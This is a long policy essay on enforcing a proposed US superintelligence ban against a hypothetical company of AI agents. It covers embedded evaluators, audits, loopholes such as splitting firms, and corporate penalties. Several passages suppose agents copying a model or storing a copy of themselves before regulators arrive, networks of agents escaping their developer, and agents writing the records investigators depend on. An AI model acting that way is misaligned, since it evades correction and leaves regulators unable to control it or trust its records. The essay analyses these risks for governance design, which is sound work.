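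The September guidelines don't cover how a company uses a model internally or how it releases one, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) fills part of this gap. It describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. Nuclear regulators use similar hold points, where an operator needs the regulator's consent to continue. But OpenAI reviews itself, under a committee of its foundation's board, and can change the procedure when it likes.

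David Robinson, who led OpenAI's work on safety transparency until he resigned, argues that AI developers have far less redundancy than nuclear engineering or aviation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. Those industries learned what to put in a safety case from fatal accidents. AI developers have much less experience to learn from, so a regulator shouldn't assume that an AI safety case gives the same assurance as one for a nuclear plant or an aircraft.

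### Examiners inside the company

American bank regulators keep examiners at the largest banks year-round because a bank knows its own risks better than any outsider does. Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to these examiners but admits the comparison is imperfect, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Such evaluators are clearly needed, since in July 2026 even OpenAI learned late what its own agents had done.

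In October, six people from METR, the nonprofit that had measured Anthropic's research speed, received office space at Anthropic, company computers and roughly the same internal access as the company's own risk teams. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that employees can talk to them as they would to a colleague, except about customer data, legally protected communications and the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can remove information in narrow categories set in advance. METR can say publicly whether it thinks the removals were justified.

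METR's terms are unusually good, even among Anthropic's outside evaluators. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes a three-level system with only METR at the top. Evaluators at the lowest level do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

OpenAI's evaluators have less access. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outsiders "employee-like access" in September, and the company signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in November. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes safety researcher Sydney Von Arx as saying that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replies that there are no standards yet for this kind of work and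 that it expects to deepen the relationships.

Apollo's contract with OpenAI has a narrow scope. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that a team of six will spend four months on four claims, including that training didn't reward models for working against their developers and that models haven't tried this during internal use. These are sensible claims for a safety evaluation to check, but none concerns whether people still run the company. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can report a refusal to confirm.

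Resident examiners need employees who can tell them about the firm. Von Arx explains that employees help outsiders "find your blind spots", and bank examiners rely on the same kind of conversation. The example company has 12 people to ask, and each may know very little about what the agents did last week. Examiners would have more written evidence than at a bank, since agents can leave a transcript of everything they do. OpenAI's guidelines recommend storing transcripts so that nobody can alter them later. But transcripts can't replace an employee who chooses to approach an examiner with a concern.

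Human employees don't always feel free to do that either. OpenAI fired three safety employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that two of them believe the real reason was how they communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputes this. A licensing law could protect such conversations, and that protection would be necessary at a company where a dozen people are the only potential witnesses.

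The number of examiners matters too. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people can't audit a frontier developer and will spend most of their time trying to keep up. At the example company, each of six examiners would watch 5,000 agents. Krell is right that they couldn't review everything, but they wouldn't need to if the regulator had a short list of reserved decisions. Six people could thoroughly examine 100 such decisions a year.

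It is harder to make evaluators independent while the company chooses them. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture for its evaluation work, although the two already do business together. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* explains that METR takes no payment but accepts model access and free use of the models from the companies it evaluates. Bank examiners, by contrast, work for the government, which decides where to send them.

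Even government examiners with legal powers can be too slow. The Federal Reserve's review of Silicon Valley Bank found that supervisors had identified many of its weaknesses but hadn't forced it to fix them quickly enough. The bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed in March 2023, after customers withdrew more than $40 billion in a day. A company of AI agents could change at least as fast, so its examiner would need the power to halt a training run immediately and settle any dispute afterwards.

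### What was binding by the end of 2026

None of the evaluators at Anthropic or OpenAI has that power, and no law required the companies to invite them. The White House accord of September 2026, which Trump and six large technology companies agreed to, is also voluntary. It encourages the companies to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". OpenAI presents its four agreements as part of keeping its commitment under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A company that never signed, such as the example company, has made no such commitment.

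Some states have gone further. Illinois' SB 315 requires audits, and California passed two laws in September, SB 813 and AB 1405, that create a framework for independent evaluations and audits of AI systems, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. But without a standard to check against, an auditor can confirm that a company follows its own safety plan but has no basis for rejecting a bad plan. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the policy group ARI, says that no law or current proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks. ARI wants the government to set that standard and approve any private auditors. To enforce a ban, an audit would have to check who makes a company's decisions as well as whether its models are safe.

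Without a standard for adequate safeguards, courts have to settle the question after something has gone wrong. California sued OpenAI in November over its safeguards, and Blycha and colleagues describe the case as a test of whether those safeguards were adequate. A licence would settle much of this question before the training run.

The federal government has already acted a little like a licensing authority. According to ARI, in June 2026 it effectively restricted the release of Anthropic's most capable models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, which ARI calls "a de facto frontier AI licensing scheme". This scheme lacked the most useful parts of a real licensing system, such as published conditions and a procedure for meeting them, and it covered the release of models rather than how their developers were run.

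OpenAI wants mandatory national rules and says nobody should pursue fully autonomous recursive self-improvement until it is safe. Its proposed international standards could cover human oversight of automated research, which a licence would need to address. But the company says these standards wouldn't automatically create licences or approval requirements, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI*. A government could adopt the standards and add the licence itself.

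OpenAI's leaders have since proposed something closer to a licence. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want shared limits on how far superintelligent systems may exceed human abilities. A developer would have to prove its safeguards were sufficient before its models passed each limit. The proposal leaves open who would enforce this and what role governments would play.

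It would also miss the example company. OpenAI would base the limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and on other evaluations. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity figures are hard to compare between developers and don't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. They also don't capture gains from organization, because a model has the same perplexity whether a company runs one copy or 30,000, and whether or not anyone supervises them.

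## Could such a company escape the ban, and could it be punished?

Reorganizing a company of people is slow and expensive, but the example company could divide its agents between two new firms in an afternoon. Sanders plans to revive the ban bill when the new Congress convenes in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*, so the bill's sponsors can still change the text to prevent this. Courts and regulators already have tools against most of the likely loopholes, but developed them for companies staffed by people.

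### Splitting the research budget

If a law applied Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion spending trigger to each legal entity separately, the example company could escape by moving half of its $1.4 billion research budget to a second firm with the same owners. Each firm would then spend only $700 million. The research could go on as before, because agents in both firms could use the same models and read each other's results.

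| Arrangement | Yearly research spending | Each firm counted alone | Firms under common control counted together |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company | $1.4 billion | Covered | Covered |
| Two firms, same owners | $700 million each | Missed | Covered |
| Two firms, unrelated owners | $700 million each | Missed | Missed, unless one controls the other in practice |

The best-known doctrine against such arrangements is veil piercing. Owners normally risk only what they invested in a company, but a court can hold them liable for its debts if they treated it as an extension of themselves and limiting their liability would be unjust. Judges look for signs such as mixed bank accounts, missing meeting minutes and too little capital. Agents could easily keep perfect minutes and separate accounts for both firms. Veil piercing also makes one party pay another's debts after something has gone wrong, which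 doesn't settle whether two firms' research spending should count together.

The integrated enterprise test comes closer. American courts use it to decide whether several firms are really one employer. This can determine, for example, whether federal law against job discrimination applies, since it covers only employers with at least 15 employees. Courts ask whether the firms share operations, management, ownership and control over labour relations, and many give the last factor the most weight. That factor reveals little about a company with 30,000 agents and 12 employees. A legislature could replace it with control over the agents, meaning who writes their instructions, sets their permissions and pays for their computing power.

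Banking law offers the best model for a common-control rule. Under the Bank Holding Company Act, one company controls another if it holds at least 25% of any class of voting shares, can choose most of the directors, or, in the Federal Reserve's judgment, has a controlling influence over management. Under a 2020 rule, the Fed presumes control at a lower shareholding when the two companies do more business together or share more managers. A ban with a common-control rule would count the two halves of the example company together, and their combined $1.4 billion would exceed the trigger again. California's SB 53 already combines affiliates in this way, but only for revenue.

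A longer accounting period or a lower threshold also makes splitting harder. A New York bill known as RAISE Act 2.0 would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on its models over three years, according to PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations*. If all of the example company's research spending counted, it would total $4.2 billion over that period. Two firms would each still exceed the threshold at $2.1 billion, so the company would have to split into at least five. But agents could presumably do the accounts for five firms about as easily as for two, so New York would still need a common-control rule.

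The case is harder if copies of the same managing agent run two firms that have different owners and no contract with each other. The copies could choose research programmes that fit together without communicating. But thousands of unrelated businesses rent the same models, so a shared manager can't be enough to show common control. A regulator could instead add up the spending of every firm that contributes to the same model, whoever owns the firms. That would cover two firms that take turns improving a model, though it might also cover some volunteer open-source projects.

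More generally, the ban bill from Sanders and Casar would punish anyone who attempts to "circumvent" the pause or the ban. This provision would work best against a company that split itself after the law passed, since its records would probably show why. A founder who had set up two firms from the start could more easily claim a business reason for the separation.

### Contractors and hired signatures

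The example company could also pay other firms to do its research. A spending trigger can still cover the company if it counts payments to contractors. The US tax credit for research already counts 65% of most such payments, and a ban could count all of them. If the company bought $1.4 billion of research from 20 laboratories, it would still exceed the trigger, even though each received only $70 million.

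Rules about who makes decisions are easier to evade by hiring outsiders. Suppose the company hired a consultancy with 200 scientists to approve its training runs. If the scientists understood the plans and sometimes refused them, people would be making the decisions and the law would have achieved its aim. But if the company replaced any consultancy that refused, the approvals would be a formality. To prevent this, the law could require a regulator's consent before the company dismissed anyone who makes the decisions reserved for people.

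A company could also try to escape the ban by hiring nominal employees. Tax courts often disregard a transaction that has no real purpose except to avoid tax, and a judge could similarly disregard 128 people the company hired to improve its ratio of staff to agents. The judge would need evidence that they did nothing, which a test with planted proposals could provide.

### Moving abroad

A laboratory with 3,000 employees can't easily leave the country, because many of them would refuse to go. The example company would mainly have to send its models and code to a foreign data centre. A model of the size it uses would probably take up a few hundred gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

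Congress can forbid Americans to do something anywhere in the world, as it has with bribing foreign officials. But American courts presume that a statute applies only inside the country unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise, as the Supreme Court explained in *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010). A ban would therefore need to cover conduct abroad explicitly. The bill's reported prohibition on funding superintelligence could then matter a lot, because American investors would risk prosecution if they kept funding the company after it moved abroad. But foreign investors could replace them.

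For everything else, the bill relies on diplomacy and trade. The new AI department would work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence, Roll Call reports, and Teknófilo mentions possible export controls on computing infrastructure. Casar told reporters that some people, including some in the tech industry, object to a mandatory pause in the United States without an international agreement. Their objection is stronger for automated companies than for conventional laboratories, because an automated company can leave much faster. However, another government could stop such a company from relocating there by adopting the same company-level rule.

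### Agents with no company

A government cannot apply a company-level rule to a network of agents that has no company. Even a zero-member company has a registered name and an address for legal papers, whereas an unregistered network has no charter to revoke or board to inspect.

If people are behind the network, a court can often treat it as a legal person anyway. In 2021, the founders of a cryptocurrency trading platform handed it over to a DAO, whose members voted on how to run it. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission alleged that the founders wanted to make the platform "enforcement-proof". The agency delivered its lawsuit through the platform's help chat and an online forum. In 2023, a federal court treated the DAO as an unincorporated association, fined it $643,542 and ordered its website shut down. But a network of agents that had escaped from its developer would have no members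 for a court to find.

Such a network would still need computers. If the example company's agents cost $700 million a year to run, that would rent about 40,000 H100 chips at $2 an hour. A network without a company would have to rent that many under false names or use them illegally, and somebody would probably notice. But Anthropic has warned that a self-replicating AI worm could spread without data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*. Slow connections between home computers would make it hard for a worm running on them to train a model as large as the example company's. It could still do a lot of damage, and more efficient designs would reduce the computing power it needed. Governments would have to fight it with cybersecurity and rules for anyone who sells or rents out chips.

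### How a government ends a company

The government still needs a way to punish a company it can reach. The ban bill's sponsors propose the "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains this as forcing a company to dissolve, cancelling its charter and permanently ending its business.

Most American companies get their charters from states, which can revoke them. In Delaware, the attorney general can ask the Court of Chancery to revoke a charter if the company has abused its powers. States also cancel many charters for unpaid taxes or missing reports, but a company can usually restore its charter by paying what it owes.

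States very rarely revoke a large company's charter as punishment. New York did so in 1890, when its highest court upheld the forfeiture of the North River Sugar Refining Company's charter because the company had joined an illegal monopoly, the Sugar Trust. The trust reorganized as a New Jersey corporation the next year, and by 1892 it controlled about 98% of American sugar refining. Governments today usually give large firms milder penalties. In 2024, TD Bank pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money and agreed to pay about $3 billion. Regulators limited the size of its American business but let the bank stay open.

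The accounting firm Arthur Andersen is the usual example of a company destroyed by a prosecution. Andersen employed about 28,000 people in the United States and audited the energy company Enron. As investigators closed in, Andersen employees shredded large numbers of Enron documents. Prosecutors charged the firm with obstruction of justice in March 2002, and a jury convicted it in June. Clients had started leaving before the trial, and the firm gave up auditing public companies by the end of August because a convicted felon couldn't do that work. The court itself didn't dissolve the firm. In 2005, the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction because the jury instructions were too loose, but by then almost nothing was left of the firm.

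Prosecutors have since been wary of charging large companies, partly because innocent employees lose their jobs. But a conviction may be less likely to destroy a company than they think. In *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty* (2013), Gabriel Markoff found no publicly traded company that had failed because of a conviction between 2001 and 2010. Andersen was unusually vulnerable because its business depended on being trusted and it needed a licence.

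Closing the example company would eliminate 12 jobs, so a government might find it much easier to impose the corporate death penalty on it. A mistaken closure would also be easier to reverse, because a court could return a sealed copy of a model, whereas it couldn't reassemble 28,000 accountants three years later.

Andersen's abilities survived its closure, though, because partners moved to competitors, often with their teams and clients. That did no harm, since nobody wanted to eliminate auditing. A ban on superintelligence would aim to eliminate the capability, but AI agents could move to a competitor while their copies stayed where they were.

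### The bill's penalties

Accounts of the ban bill describe different penalties for people with power in a company and for everyone else. Teknófilo's account is the most detailed, and HK01 also reports forced dissolution as a penalty.

| Who or what | Penalty | At the example company |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-makers at authorized companies, and outsiders, who recklessly break the law | Fines and up to 20 years in prison | Possibly directors, managers and investors |
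| People without decision-making roles | A 10-year ban from the AI industry | Possibly most of the 12 employees |
| The company | Loss of authorization and forced dissolution | It has no authorization to lose |
| Property tied to the violation | Forfeiture, with a right to appeal | Models, code and any chips it owns |

Losing its authorization would be a serious threat to a large laboratory, but the example company never needed one because its models are below the pause threshold. Its lack of authorization also makes the prison rule harder to apply. If everyone who works outside an authorized company counts as an outsider, even a junior employee at the example company might risk 20 years in prison, while someone with the same job at an authorized laboratory would risk only the industry ban. The sponsors probably didn't intend this, and they could fix it by defining who counts as a decision-maker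 at any company that breaks the law.

The 10-year ban would remove an automated company's last few people but leave the agents, which did most of the prohibited work. A law could also bar the model that ran the company, but lawyers would argue over whether a slightly retrained version was the same model.

The ban would work better on companies whose employees might report them. Teknófilo mentions possible whistleblower exemptions and protection against retaliation. The Los Angeles Times reports that employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind were among the bill's endorsers, so large developers probably have staff who would report a violation, whereas the example company has hardly any staff to protect.

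TechRadar also writes that violators could be broken up. This would be a poor punishment for the example company, because each half could keep a full copy of the models, the code and every agent.

### Whose intent counts?

Under US federal law, a company is usually guilty of a crime if an employee commits one on the job, at least partly for the company's benefit. The Supreme Court accepted this principle in 1909, in a case about a railroad's illegal rebates. Most serious crimes also require a guilty state of mind, and courts attribute employees' state of mind to the company. During Arthur Andersen's trial, the jurors asked whether they all had to agree on which employee had acted corruptly. The judge said they didn't, but each juror had to believe that some employee had.

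At the example company, an agent could start a prohibited training run without any person knowing. Courts would then have no person's guilty mind to attribute to the company. Some courts combine what different employees knew, so they can treat a bank as knowing about an illegal pattern that no single clerk saw. But this rule also depends on human knowledge, so it wouldn't help prosecutors if none of the 12 employees knew any part of the plan.

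Congress could solve this for the company by treating what its agents do and record as the company's own acts and knowledge, much as Arbel and colleagues would for an A-corp. The agents' transcripts might even give prosecutors better evidence than usual. Alternatively, Australia's Criminal Code lets prosecutors prove a company's intent by showing that its culture encouraged or tolerated the crime. For a company of agents, the closest thing to a culture would be their standing instructions and the scores that shaped them in training.

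Imprisoning a director as a decision-maker is harder, because the prosecutor has to prove that she made important decisions for the company while also proving that people didn't make them, to show that the company was fully automated. The director could agree that the agents ran everything and say that she only signed.

The prosecutor could charge her for letting that happen. Tom's Guide reports that the bill's prison terms apply to people who violate it "recklessly", which in criminal law usually means ignoring a known, serious risk. A director who had agreed to sign whatever the agents proposed would have trouble claiming she saw no risk. If she had deliberately avoided finding out what they were doing, courts could often treat that as knowledge.

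American law has gone further for food and drugs. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a Baltimore warehouse. The chain had 36,000 employees and he had delegated the cleaning, but he had the authority to make sure it was done. He paid a fine of $250. A judge would be far more reluctant to impose 20 years in prison on the same reasoning.

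A certification requirement would avoid much of the difficulty. After Enron collapsed, Congress required chief executives to certify their companies' financial reports, and one who wilfully certifies a false report can get up to 20 years in prison. PYMNTS reports that RAISE Act 2.0 would similarly require a senior officer to certify a developer's filings, along with quarterly reports on AI-run research. If an officer at the example company had to certify that named people made every reserved decision, a false certificate would be that officer's own act. The prosecutor would have to prove what the officer knew, but wouldn't have to find a human who had decided to start the training run.

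### Would the threat of punishment work?

An AI agent has no liberty or property to lose, so prison can't deter it and a fine can't take anything from it. A penalty can influence it only through its goals. An agent that manages a company for profit has a reason to keep the company from being dissolved, so Arbel and colleagues may be right that such companies would respond to the law. But the same agent might treat a fine as an ordinary business cost.

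Fines under RAISE Act 2.0 are up to $1 million a day for a first violation and $3 million a day for later ones. A full year at the higher rate would cost about $1.1 billion. That is more than the example company's revenue but less than its research budget, so the company could budget for the fine if investors kept funding it.

Deterrence could also backfire, because an agent whose main goal is to finish its research would have a reason to store a copy of itself somewhere safe before the regulator arrived. Developers can train agents to obey the law whatever the penalty, and this would probably do more good than any fine, but a legislature can't assume that the training worked.

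Owners do respond to penalties, but dissolution limits their loss to the money they put in. Suppose investors have put $2 billion into the example company. They think it has a 1% chance of building a superintelligence before regulators stop it, and that the superintelligence would be worth $1 trillion to them. Their expected gain is $10 billion, five times what they could lose. The threat of prison matters much more to such investors than the threat of dissolution. It also has to deter them in advance, because nobody knows whether a government could punish the owners of a superintelligence once it existed.

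### What dissolution leaves behind

When a company dissolves in the ordinary way, it sells its property, pays its creditors and distributes what remains to its shareholders. The example company's property includes the models and the research code. Without forfeiture, the owners could lose the company but keep everything they need to start another.

This makes forfeiture the most important of the bill's penalties for an automated company. It would have to cover the designs and training data as well as the models, because someone who knew the recipe could repeat the company's largest training run for about $11 million at the chip prices assumed earlier. The reported wording includes intellectual property, which should help. Regulators have ordered companies to delete models before, as in 2021, when the Federal Trade Commission made the photo company Everalbum delete facial recognition models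 it had built with users' photos.

Everalbum had no AI agents that could hide a copy of its models. Tom's Hardware reports that under a bill Anthropic supports, an evaluator who found a severe risk would have 72 hours to report it to the Commerce Department, and a federal judge would then decide whether to halt the model's release. That procedure protects developers from hasty officials, but it could also give agents time to copy a model, since copying 500 gigabytes over a one-gigabit connection takes a little over an hour. To seize the example company's models, the government would need a court order kept secret from the company until officers and cloud providers had cut off its computers. US trade-secret law already allows similar surprise seizures in extraordinary cases.

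Even a surprise seizure takes only the copies investigators know about. The company might have backups abroad, and a customer might have received one of its models under contract. Investigators could use the company's records to search for other copies, but the company's AI agents would have written those records.

### The people who remain

The best reply to all this is that an automated company still depends on people and firms that the law can punish in the usual way. The example company has directors, employees and investors, and it needs tens of thousands of chips, electricity and bank accounts. Threatening its suppliers with punishment can work even if none of them planned the violation. If its cloud providers cut it off, nearly all of its agents stop.

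General law doesn't make suppliers responsible for everything their customers do. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court held that social media companies hadn't aided a terrorist attack merely because the Islamic State used their ordinary services. A cloud provider that rented chips to the example company on its usual terms could make a similar argument. A ban would need to state what providers must check. For instance, it could require them to identify any customer that rents more than 1,000 chips and ask who approves its training runs. A provider that ignored a false or missing answer could then reasonably count as reckless.

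The same approach works for large investors. A fund that wires $100 million to a developer with 12 employees and 30,000 agents can ask who runs the company, but someone who owns a small stake through a pension plan can't, and shouldn't face prison for owning it.

This reply is convincing for a company with a $1.4 billion research budget, because its orders are too large for a supplier to overlook. If better designs let a similar company run on 400 chips, its bill at $2 per chip per hour would be about $7 million a year. It could pay that out of revenue, without investors, and no cloud provider would think the order unusual.
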